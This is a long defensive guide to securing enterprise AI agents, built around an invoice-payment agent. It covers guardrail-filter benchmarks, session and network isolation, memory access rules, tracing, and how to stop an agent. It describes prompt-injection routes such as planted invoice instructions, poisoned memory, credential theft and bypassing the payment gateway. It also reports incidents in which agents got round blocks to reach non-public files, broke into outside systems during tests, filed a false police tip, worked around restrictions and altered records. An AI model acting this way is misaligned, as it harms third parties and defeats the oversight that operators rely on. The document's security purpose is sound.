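*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers more of what a model produces. It tested 18 filter models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and final answers that four models generated in response. Three other models labelled each text as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people checked cases where the models gave no verifiable evidence. The filters' average F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, was 75.75% for prompts, 70.53% for final answers and 66.31% for reasoning.

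The most balanced model on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Its F1 score was 91% because 57% of the prompts were unsafe. At the same rates, the filter would raise about 91,000 false alarms on the million tool results above while catching 90 attacks. Wu and colleagues also found that encoding a request in simple ways severely weakened even the best models.

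Language affected results in ways that are hard to predict. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but Jinno reports that Amazon's filter tended to score lower on Japanese than on English. A company whose suppliers write in several languages should test its filter in each language.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which tested the team's own small Russian and English filter against 34 other open models on 19 groups of benchmarks. The filter ranked third overall, and fifth without the three groups the team had built. It caught all but 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlapped with its training data. Nobody outside the team has reproduced the comparison with the other models.

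Across all the benchmarks, the filter flagged 26.8% of harmless items and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. The first figure would be too high for production use, but benchmarks often include harmless texts chosen to resemble harmful ones. The filter flagged 1.6% of ordinary Russian requests in the team's own test set. Seven of the 19 groups contained no harmless examples, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly on them.

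The filter's main advantage is speed. It took a median of 14.3 milliseconds to return a result, compared with 243 milliseconds for the slowest of the 15 models the team timed.

Young, Wu and colleagues, and Oblakov and colleagues did not test Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields, Model Armor or Salesforce's trust layer. They tested open models from Google, Meta and other large companies, but those results may not apply to the same companies' cloud products. Young left out commercial services because their terms of use restricted adversarial testing. A buyer should therefore ask for permission to run such tests before signing a contract, and the tests should include tool results like those its agents receive.

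### A cheap layer that can't work alone

Filters are useful because they are fast, require few changes to an agent and can detect problems that rules about tool calls can't express. No rule about vendors or amounts would have stopped the false report in the test by Aljumaily and colleagues, but a filter might have caught the planted instruction behind it. Filters can also keep an employee's bank details out of an email that the rules would permit.

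A filter is a poor final barrier against a payment that must never happen, because an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version gets through. AWS lets customers combine a filter's score with limits on a tool call's arguments in one policy. A company could, for example, set a strict threshold for payments above $1,000 and a looser one for smaller payments. False alarms would then interrupt fewer payments, and the strict threshold would still apply where a mistake would cost the most.

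Most filters wouldn't flag the subscription renewal. The most likely exception is Microsoft's task adherence check, which is in preview and aims to detect actions that don't fit the user's request. It could flag the renewal as something Maria never asked for, but only if it classified renewing the document-signing service as outside the task of keeping the invoices moving, the same judgement the agent got wrong.

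## How sessions, networks and data are kept apart

Besides calling a payment tool, an invoice agent might write and run a short program to add up a spreadsheet of 400 invoices. The program can open files and connect to other computers without making a tool call for each step, so its actions may never pass through a gateway or content filter. If text planted in an invoice influenced the program, the company depends on the environment where the program runs to limit what it can do.

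A harness doesn't provide those limits by itself, as OpenAI points out. They come from barriers around the harness and the code it runs.

| Barrier | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine or container for each session | One user's agent reading another user's files | Any harm within the agent's own session |
| File and process limits | Code changing protected files or running indefinitely | Misuse of files and programs the agent needs |
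| Restricted outbound network access | Code sending data to unapproved addresses | Data leaks through approved addresses |
| A credential broker, which keeps secrets outside the model's context | The model revealing a password or key | Misuse of whatever access the broker provides |

### One machine per session

AgentCore Runtime, the part of Amazon's platform that runs agents, became generally available on 13 October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). Each session gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and file system. Unlike containers on one host, which usually share the core of an operating system, microVMs each have their own. A flaw in a shared core can let code in one container reach another.

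According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, an undated page, AgentCore shuts down a microVM after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total, unless the customer changes these defaults. It then wipes the memory, and any files are lost unless the customer has set up persistent storage. But the session identifier remains valid, and the next request that uses it starts a new microVM, which can run for another eight hours. The time limit therefore doesn't cap how long an agent can work on a task.

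AgentCore uses microVMs to separate sessions, but it doesn't check which user a session belongs to. The company's application chooses the session identifier. If a bug attaches Maria's identifier to an intern's request, the request goes to Maria's microVM, where the agent may still have her files and conversation. AWS leaves it to the customer to prevent this. In one code sample, AWS builds the identifier from a user number and a conversation number, and mentions a random value as an alternative. The random value is safer because an outsider could guess the numbers, and some applications might accept an identifier without checking who sent it.

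Limits inside the microVM are weaker. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, also undated, explains that persistent storage records file permissions but doesn't enforce them, because the agent is the microVM's only user. Marking last month's payment file read-only therefore won't stop the agent from overwriting it. A company has to keep a file out of the session to protect it.

AWS also lets callers run shell commands directly in a session. These commands can read all the container's files and any credentials in the microVM, so AWS advises against giving permission to run them to everyone who can use the agent.

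### Secrets that code can still read

AgentCore Identity acts as a credential broker for outside services such as Slack and GitHub. It stores their keys and OAuth credentials to keep them out of the agent's code and logs.

The agent also has an execution role, an identity in the customer's AWS account with permissions for Amazon's own services. AgentCore supplies this role's credentials at a local address inside the microVM, and any code running there can read them. A planted instruction could lead the agent to write a program that fetches and prints the credentials, which would put them in the model's context.

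The role should therefore have very few permissions. AWS warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production. It also says the role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the agent, which helps keep the agent from becoming a confused deputy.

Each microVM also contains a small management server that can provide shell access to the session. An agent with a general tool for fetching web pages might be able to reach this server, so AWS tells customers to keep such tools from connecting to the local machine. Misusing the server can disrupt that session but can't affect others.

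### Where the agent can connect

AgentCore Runtime uses public networking by default. AWS's developer reference describes this mode as suitable for "less sensitive or open-use scenarios". Callers must still authenticate, but no network rule stops the agent's code from sending a list of suppliers to a third party's server.

AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, a May 2026 post, describes four set-ups. Three of them use a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer controls within AWS.

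| Set-up | Who can reach the agent | Where the agent can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anyone on the internet with valid credentials | The internet |
| VPC | Anyone on the internet with valid credentials | Private systems, and the internet if the customer adds a route |
| VPC with an access policy on the agent | Authorised callers from approved networks | Private systems, and the internet if the customer adds a route |
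| Isolated VPC | Authorised callers from approved private networks | Private systems and selected AWS services |

Connecting the agent to a private network (second row) doesn't block access to it from the public internet, though an administrator might assume it does.

According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, an agent in a VPC cannot reach the internet until the customer adds a route. Security groups, which act as firewalls, determine which addresses and ports the agent can connect to. Agents with the same subnets and security groups share a network connection, so the invoice agent needs its own security group if it is the only one that should reach the payment system.

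Many agents need at least one outside service, and allowing access to it can let through more traffic than intended. In a sample project described in AWS's *Network architecture*, the agent uses GitHub, and its security group allows encrypted web traffic to any address. A DNS firewall restricts which domain names the agent can look up, but code that already has a numeric address could bypass the firewall because it doesn't need to look up a name. Even a perfect list of allowed domains would include GitHub, where an attacker can open an account and receive stolen files.

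An isolated VPC has a similar weak point because it needs a connection to S3, Amazon's storage service, to fetch the agent's software image. AWS recommends restricting that connection to the storage location that holds the images. If the customer leaves it open to all of S3, a program could copy invoices to storage that an attacker controls.

### Going around the gateway

The $5,000 payment limit applies only to payments that pass through the gateway. OpenAI warns that an agent with a shell and unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls. If the payment system also accepts calls from the internet, and the agent's code can get a credential for it, the code could pay $8,000 directly without triggering the gateway's rules.

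A company can block this route in several ways. It can let the agent's network reach the gateway but not the payment system, make the payment system accept calls only from the gateway, or give the payment credential to the gateway and not the agent. All three are worth doing, since any one of them could be misconfigured.

The payment system doesn't need a public address either. Since April 2026, AgentCore's gateway has been able to reach tools inside a customer's VPC, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway and Identity support VPC egress* (2026). But if the agent runs in the same VPC, the payment system's firewall must still block direct connections from the agent.

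Callers who can reach an agent directly can also bypass the gateway that companies often put in front of it to control who can use the agent and to screen their requests. AWS says such controls "only protect you if all traffic actually flows through the gateway", so the customer has to configure the agent to accept requests only from the gateway.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

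In 2026, Anthropic found that several of its cybersecurity tests had run with unintended internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An assessment Anthropic published on 9 September added a fourth incident, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August.

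The same outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

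Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

These incidents happened in laboratory tests, where the models had instructions to hack a target and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products. They are therefore weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would attack anyone, but better evidence about isolation, because the same configuration mistake could happen in any company's network. A company can test its own set-up by trying to reach an unapproved address from inside a session, and can repeat the test whenever the network changes.

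### How Microsoft's defaults differ

Microsoft's closest equivalent to AgentCore Runtime is hosted agents in Foundry. On 22 April 2026, when these were in public preview, Microsoft (2026) announced that each session would have its own sandbox, isolated by the same kind of technology that separates virtual machines.

| | AgentCore Runtime | Foundry hosted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | One microVM per session | One virtual-machine sandbox per session |
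| Default idle limit | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Files after the idle limit | Deleted, unless the customer adds storage | Saved for when the session resumes |
| How long a session can last | Until the customer deletes the agent's runtime | Up to 30 days |

The Foundry details come from Microsoft's undated page *Manage hosted agent sessions*. Saving files by default is convenient for an agent that takes several days to reconcile accounts, but a malicious file from an invoice could still be there when the session resumes a week later. On AgentCore, that risk arises only if the customer turns on persistent storage.

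Network isolation on Foundry also depends on the customer. Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service is GA* (16 March 2026) says the service offers private networking, with no public outbound access, to customers who bring their own virtual network. But Microsoft's *What are hosted agents?*, which describes an earlier preview, says hosted agents didn't work in network-isolated Foundry resources. A buyer should confirm that private networking now covers hosted agents.

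InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Foundry's hosted agents run on the same sandboxes that Microsoft offers through Azure Container Apps. A Microsoft toolkit for those sandboxes lets a company list the hosts that code may contact. A proxy at the edge of the sandbox blocks all others, even if a rule in the agent's own program allows them.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Destroying a microVM doesn't erase what the agent has saved elsewhere. Many agents keep a long-term memory of conversations, preferences and facts that they can use in later sessions. AgentCore Memory is Amazon's service for this.

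Memory can expose one user's data to another. By default, a company's application makes all requests to AgentCore Memory with its own AWS role, according to AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway*. Each request includes an `actorId`, which identifies whose memories it concerns, but the service can't verify who is behind the request. If the application sends the wrong `actorId`, an intern could receive Maria's notes on a confidential acquisition.

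On 28 August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced a way to move this check out of the application. The company puts a gateway in front of Memory, and the gateway compares each request with the user's signed token. The rule below follows the pattern in AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* and lets users list only their own saved events.

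```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Memory___POST:/memories/{memoryId}/actor/{actorId}/sessions/{sessionId}",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("sub") &&
  context has input && context.input has actorId &&
  context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")
};
```

If the intern's token arrives with Maria's `actorId`, the two values don't match and the gateway refuses the request. The company needs similar rules for the other operations it uses, because the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits.

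Existing applications may need changes first, because many use an internal staff number as the `actorId`, which won't match the subject in the token. The company can add the staff number to the token, separate memories in another way, or start saving new ones under the token's subject. AWS recommends trying the rules in log-only mode, partly because a rule can pass validation and still block legitimate requests that lack a field the rule uses.

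The rules cover 12 operations but not the three that create, update or delete records in batches, because the policy engine can't check each record in a batch separately. The customer can only allow or block a batch operation as a whole, using ordinary AWS permissions. The application can still reach Memory directly unless the customer restricts access so that requests must go through the gateway.

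Memory can spread harmful instructions as well as private data. Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains an instruction to remember that vendor V-104 has a new bank account, and the agent saves this under Maria's name. A month later, Maria asks the agent to pay V-104, and the agent retrieves the false account number. The access rule allows this because Maria is reading her own memories. If everyone in accounts payable shares a memory, her colleagues' agents could use the false number too.

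OpenAI recommends isolating and reviewing persistent context, and making sure it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. For the invoice agent, the simplest protection is to take bank details only from the vendor's official record.

### Promises about customer data

Vendors' promises about customer data combine technical controls and contract terms. Customers can often configure or test the controls, but they mostly have to trust vendors to follow the terms.

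| Promise | Technical controls | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Deletion settings and time limits | Deletion of the vendor's backups and other copies |
| No training on customer data | Sending less data, or running the model in-house | The vendor's commitment not to use what it receives |
| Region of processing | Choice of region, and network rules | Where the vendor and its suppliers store and handle data |
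| Tenant separation | MicroVMs, access rules and encryption | Who is liable if the separation fails |

Retention periods can differ within a single product. AgentCore destroys a session's microVM when the session stops, but AWS states a 30-day retention period for session data in its code interpreter, which runs programs for agents. AgentCore Memory is designed to keep data after a session ends. A promise to delete "session data" may therefore cover only some of the data an agent leaves behind.

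A promise not to train on customer data is almost entirely a contract term, because customers can't inspect what goes into a vendor's models. Encryption adds little assurance. By default, AWS encrypts AgentCore Runtime's stored data with keys that AWS owns, which protects the data if someone steals a disk but doesn't technically prevent AWS from reading it. OpenAI notes that even when a company runs the agent in-house, prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may still go to an outside model provider. The company then needs the same promise from that provider as well as from any platform vendor.

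An agent runs in the region the company chooses, but its tools may send data elsewhere. In its documentation on hosted agents, Microsoft makes customers responsible for whether data leaves their geographic boundaries through third-party systems, and accepts no responsibility for the use of those systems. A company can set up separate deployments in each region, a design shown in Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (26 October 2026), and block unapproved addresses. But if an approved payment provider in Frankfurt copies its records to Virginia, the company's network rules can't stop it, so the provider's contract has to specify where the records may go.

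## What is recorded, and how an agent is stopped

Suppose the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription, and a month later someone in finance asks who agreed to another year. To find out, an investigator needs a trace, the linked record of the steps the agent took on one task. Each step is recorded as a span with a start time, an end time and an identifier. The span also includes the identifiers of the trace and of the step that led to it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. In Microsoft's Agent 365, one tree covers a single user message and the agent's reply, according to the company's undated page *Agent 365 observability concepts*. If Maria sends the agent five messages, the investigator must piece together five trees.

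### A trace of the renewal

In this simplified trace, the gateway applies the vendor and payment rules described earlier, which allow the renewal.

| Time | Span | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | Agent invocation | Maria asks `invoice-agent` to "clear today's invoices" |
| 09:30:02 | Tool call: read inbox | An email warns that V-220's subscription lapses tomorrow |
| 09:30:05 | Model call | The model requests a payment of $900 to V-220 |
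| 09:30:06 | Policy decision | The approved-vendor rule allows the payment |
| 09:30:07 | Tool call: create payment | The payment system completes payment 5521 |
| 09:30:09 | Model call | The agent replies that today's invoices are paid |

If a rule required a purchase order, the policy decision would be to refuse a payment without one, and the trace would contain no completed payment. Responders need to see quickly whether an attempted action went through, so OpenAI advises presenting the attempt, the policy decision and the effect together.

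OpenAI's August 2026 guide also lists the minimum that a company should record. The trace covers most of it.

| OpenAI's minimum | In the trace | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent, which task | Maria, `invoice-agent` and her request | Nothing |
| Relevant context and policy | The email and the rule | The version of the rule in force that day |
| Tool action and destination | A payment to V-220 | The bank account that received it |
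| Approvals and enforcement decisions | The gateway's verdict | Nothing, since no rule required approval |
| Result and material effect | A completed payment | The new contract |
| A link to other security records | The payment number | The trace's identifier in the payment system's log |

The most serious gap in the record is the renewed contract, because the payment itself was within the rules. The payment tool can report only that money moved. To record the full effect, the company would have to enter the contract in its purchasing system and link it to payment 5521.

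### A shared format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for traces, logs and metrics. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields, so that one product can read another's records. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains in a May post that the older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. The newer conventions for generative AI add operations such as `create_agent`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, agents and MCP, with extra rules for several providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock.

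These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development" in April 2026. In June, the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry. Field names may therefore change, and an alert that searches for an old name could stop working after an update without anyone noticing.

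A vendor's claim to support OpenTelemetry describes the format of its records. A span can follow the format and still leave out Maria's name or the policy's verdict, so buyers should ask for sample traces from both a refused call and a completed one.

### What three platforms record by default

AgentCore Observability stores its records in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. By default, it mainly provides metrics such as session counts, error rates and response times, according to AWS's *Observe your agent applications on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability*, current as of August 2026. Metrics might show that an agent's payment tool ran 40 times on Tuesday, but not which vendors it paid.

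AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists spans for policy decisions as default data, but customers can't view any spans until they turn on a CloudWatch feature called Transaction Search. According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, as it stood in May 2026, AgentCore creates a log group, a container for related logs, for each agent, but doesn't deliver a gateway's logs until the customer chooses a destination. The customer also has to turn on tracing separately for the agent and the gateway, and add an OpenTelemetry library to the agent's code to get detailed spans from it.

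AWS's command-line tool does some of these steps automatically. In Jinno's *I tried out the new feature* (2026), a hands-on test from 24 July, a project created with a preview version of the tool already contained the library, and deploying the agent turned on Transaction Search. Agents on the same platform can therefore leave very different records, depending on how their developers deployed them.

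Microsoft's Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, although a page saved in June still carries a warning that features are in development. Microsoft requires developers who write agents in code to add an observability component, which sends spans (records of individual operations) to its security product Defender and its compliance product Purview. Registering an agent produces no activity data by itself, according to LevelBlue, a security services company. An agent can therefore appear in a customer's inventory with no record there of what it does.

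Copilot Studio, a low-code tool for building agents, sends its records to Agent 365 automatically, according to Microsoft's *Observability integration for Copilot Studio*. The Chinese version of the page lists some exceptions. Copilot Studio records only sessions with a signed-in user, excludes agents that serve several tenants, shortens long inputs and outputs, and does not log agents whose names exceed 42 characters. Adding "EU" to the 41-character name "Accounts Payable Invoice Processing Agent", for example, would stop that agent from being logged.

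Whether a trace includes prompts and tool contents depends on the library that produces it. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI calls captures prompts and answers only if the developer enables this. The Strands-based AWS template that Jinno used recorded the user's question and the tool's arguments and error message without changes to the code. A company that assumes content capture is off could therefore be storing the invoices its agent reads.

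### Who can change or delete the records

Jinno notes that deleting an AgentCore agent leaves its log group, including any prompts in it, in place until someone deletes the group separately. Anyone with the right permission can do that with one command.

Code that runs alongside the agent may also be able to affect the trace. In AgentCore and Agent 365, a library in the agent's own program produces many of the spans. If a planted instruction led the agent to run a malicious program, that program might be able to switch off the library or send false spans. AWS also requires the agent's execution role to have a permission that AgentCore uses to set up span delivery to the agent's log group. Malicious code that used the role's credentials might be able to interfere with that delivery.

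The gateway and the payment system keep their logs outside the agent's session, so an investigator should generally trust them over the agent's trace when the two disagree. Agents have weakened their own monitoring, and Anthropic's case studies include an agent that altered records, so companies should copy important logs to an account that no agent's credentials can reach.

### Debugging, scoring and audit evidence

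Developers use traces mostly for debugging. In Jinno's test, a calculator tool rejected any number above 1,000, and a user asked for 2,000 plus 500. Starting from the error message, Jinno used the trace identifier to find the user's question, the arguments the model had chosen and the tool's rejection. The trace also showed that the agent gave the answer anyway after the tool rejected the request. For debugging, a sample of traces is often enough, and AWS lets customers choose the sampling percentage.

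Platforms also use traces to score agents automatically, usually with another language model as the judge. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities* (17 June 2026), AWS warns that the most dangerous failures raise no error and often surface weeks later through customer complaints. Its remedy is to look for patterns across hundreds of sessions. According to AWS's release notes, AgentCore can then use the scores to recommend changes to an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and compare the old and new versions on live traffic.

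A scoring model could easily give the renewal a high score, since the agent finished its task without an error and invoices continued to be processed. If the platform then recommended instructions that produced more high scores, it might encourage more renewals. Someone at the company therefore needs to define what counts as a new commitment for the scoring model, as they would for a policy. Even then, the score would be a judgement of quality and couldn't show that anyone authorised the payment.

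Audit evidence has to meet a higher standard. It must cover every payment, because a sample may omit the disputed one. The company must also be able to show that nobody has altered the evidence, and may have to keep it for years. *Control 3.14*, a third-party guide to Microsoft's controls last checked in May 2026, recommends Agent 365 telemetry to support compliance with US record-keeping rules for financial firms. Agent 365 telemetry from Copilot Studio would be incomplete if some sessions had no signed-in user. According to the guide, Entra's dedicated sign-in log for agents was still in public preview.

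### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Suppose the trace also contains a sentence from the model: "Renewing the subscription to avoid delays to invoice processing." The investigator can't assume that this sentence describes what led to the tool call, because the model generated it in the same way as the rest of its output. If a planted instruction caused the payment, it could also have supplied an innocent reason.

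Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because the model has no record of its earlier computation. It can only produce a plausible account from the conversation, much as an outside reader would.

OpenAI's guide says that records from the harness can often help explain why an agent acted, mainly because they show what information the model was given. An investigator could replay the task in a test environment with and without the email about the lapsing subscription, running each version many times because a model's behaviour varies. If the agent renews the subscription in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none without it, the email probably prompted the renewal. The investigator can do this only if the company stored the prompts and tool results and can still use the same version of the model.

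### Two incidents found late

Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed even when records exist. In the first, on 18 June, an OpenAI research team used an internal model to research public medical spending in Australia, according to a press conference by the Australian Prime Minister (24 September 2026). After several blocked attempts, the agent found a way into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal.

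Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency that runs the portal sees the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
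| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, so the evidence had existed all along. The agency's own monitoring apparently hadn't raised an alarm either. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

The other case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and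 never forwarded it to detectives.

Anthropic judges that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Both incidents came from AI developers' research and testing, so they don't show how often a company's invoice agent would do something similar. But both developers had far more expertise in reviewing agents' records than most of their customers have.

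Searching old records is also harder than storing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company initially missed one of the break-ins described earlier because its search left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have had access. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

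A company with a payment agent can make its search much easier by deciding in advance which events should trigger an alert. It could check the purchasing system every hour for payments without a purchase order, which would have revealed the renewal on the same day. It could also look for tasks in which a tool call is denied and the agent then reaches the same goal in another way.

### How much to keep

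Late discovery is a reason to keep detailed records. If a company deletes prompts and tool results after 30 days, it can't fully reconstruct an incident that is discovered after 81 days.

But the same records can expose private information. The invoice agent's traces may contain bank details, Maria's questions and the names on a confidential legal bill. Until July 2026, AgentCore put spans from all the agents in an AWS account into one shared log group. According to Jinno, agents created since 20 July each get their own group, and the company can set separate access rules and encryption keys for it. Older agents still use the shared group unless the company changes a setting, so someone debugging a scheduling agent might be able to read the invoice agent's prompts.

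Stored conversations can also reach people outside the IT department. In November 2025, Microsoft described how Purview lets companies search, review and export agents' interactions for legal cases.

OpenAI argues that companies can preserve useful evidence without collecting all content, by keeping references and details of decisions and minimising or redacting the rest. For the invoice agent, a long-term record could contain the user, agent, tool, vendor, amount, verdict and payment number. It could store each invoice's document number and a cryptographic fingerprint instead of a copy, so the company could later check whether the file had changed.

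This works only while the original document still exists. A fraudulent email may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and without its text nobody can tell whether it contained a prompt injection. A sensible compromise is to keep full content in a restricted store for a limited time, and to keep it longer when an alert fires or a payment exceeds some threshold. The time limit should reflect how long the company takes to discover problems.

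### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Someone who notices a problem can stop the agent's work or withdraw its authority. OpenAI's guide treats these as separate operations, because ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the invoice agent obtains a token that lasts 60 minutes and passes it to a service that sends payments in batches. Ten minutes later, an administrator stops the agent. The token still works for another 50 minutes, so the service could make 1,500 more calls at a rate of one every two seconds. If each call made a payment just within the $5,000 limit, the payments could total almost $7.5 million. With a five-minute token, the service could make at most 150 calls after the agent stopped.

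Revoking an agent's token may not stop the agent immediately, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. These services will accept a revoked token until it expires. A service can prevent this by checking with the issuer on every call, which adds delay, or the issuer can notify services when it revokes a token.

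| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The agent's own loop | Work by other services that hold its tokens |
| Disable the agent's identity | The issue of new tokens | The use of tokens it already has |
| Revoke a token | Calls to services that check with the issuer | Calls to services that check only signature and expiry |
| Block the tool at the gateway | Every call to that tool through the gateway | Calls that bypass the gateway |

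Stopping an AgentCore session may be only temporary, because a later request can restart it. To keep it stopped, the administrator also has to block whoever or whatever sends those requests.

Revoking an agent's authority while it keeps running is risky because the agent may look for a way around the restriction. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its October report is a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The agent in the Medicare case also looked for other routes when it was blocked. An invoice agent that loses access to the payment system might try another credential or ask a different agent to pay. The safest response in an emergency is therefore to block the payment tool at the gateway, stop the agent and revoke its credentials as close together as possible.

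Software can take some of these steps faster than a person. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI recommends that companies limit automatic responses to bounded actions they have approved in advance. Pausing an agent's payments fits that description, since a false alarm only delays some payments, but cancelling contracts doesn't, because a mistake could be expensive to reverse.

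Neither stopping the agent nor revoking its tokens cancels the subscription. Someone at the company has to contact the vendor, and they can use the trace to help explain when the renewal happened and who requested it. OpenAI also advises practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy. In a drill, the company could stop the invoice agent in the middle of a batch, present its old token to a test version of the payment system, and time how long the system keeps accepting it.

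## Standards, control catalogues and audits

A company can't inspect most of what a vendor does inside its platform, so it asks the vendor for documents. A vendor selling an invoice agent might reply that the product addresses OWASP's Top 10, implements NIST's controls, supports MCP and has a SOC 2 report. Each of these claims refers to a different kind of document.

| Kind of document | Example | What the vendor's claim shows | What it leaves open |
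|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Someone considered these risks | Whether any control reduces them |
| Catalogue of controls | NIST's SP 800-53 | The vendor chose controls and described how it implements them | Whether they work, and how strict the settings are |
| Technical protocol | MCP | Products can exchange messages in an agreed form | Which optional protections are on |
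| Audit report | SOC 2 | An independent auditor checked certain controls | Anything outside the audit's scope or period |

A list of risks sets no requirements, so nobody can really comply with one. A vendor that claims to be "OWASP compliant" should be able to name the control it uses for each risk.

Control catalogues contain requirements, but they let each organisation set some of the details, such as how often to review permissions. A company that reviews them every week and one that reviews them every three years can both say they implement the control. Support for a protocol can guarantee even less. For example, a product can support MCP without implementing authorisation, which is optional.

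### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ranking rests mainly on expert judgement, so it doesn't measure how often each failure happens. The table lists the trust properties that each entry threatens most. In the table, a control counts as settled if engineers broadly agree on what to build and a tester can tell whether it works.

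| OWASP entry | Trust properties | Is there a settled control? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack: an attacker redirects the agent, often by prompt injection | Content screening, containment | No. Filters miss attacks, and outside limits only reduce the harm |
| 2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Least privilege, containment | Partly. Rules can check arguments but not whether a permitted action is right |
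| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Attribution, least privilege, revocability | Mostly, within one company |
| 4. Supply chain: a tool, model or component is compromised | Containment, content screening | Partly. Signed, fixed versions help, but agents also load tools while running |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Containment | Yes. Isolated machines and restricted networks |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Content screening, containment | No. Access rules separate users but don't detect false facts |
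| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Attribution | Partly. Signed messages work, but a person's limits can get lost along the chain |
| 8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through many systems | Containment, revocability | Partly. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs are better established for ordinary software |
| 9. Exploiting people's trust in agents | None fits well | No |
| 10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended behaviour | Containment, auditability, revocability | No. Companies can limit and stop such an agent but can't reliably detect it |

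Goal hijack, memory poisoning, trust exploitation and rogue agents lack a settled control for much the same reason. Preventing them requires judging what a text means or what an agent is trying to do, and fixed rules can't do that.

Trust exploitation also shows a gap in the six trust properties. If an agent gives Maria a confident but false reason to approve a new bank account, she may still approve the change even if the platform identifies the agent, restricts it and records everything.

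None of the ten risks on the list is specifically about missing records, although logging helps to investigate all of them. A vendor could therefore address all ten and still leave a customer unable to reconstruct how a payment happened.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a more detailed list, a taxonomy of attacks on agents and other machine-learning systems, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy classifies attacks, so a company that relied on it alone could overlook the subscription renewal, which involved no attacker. In OWASP's list, the renewal fits best under tool misuse.

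### Where NIST's work stands

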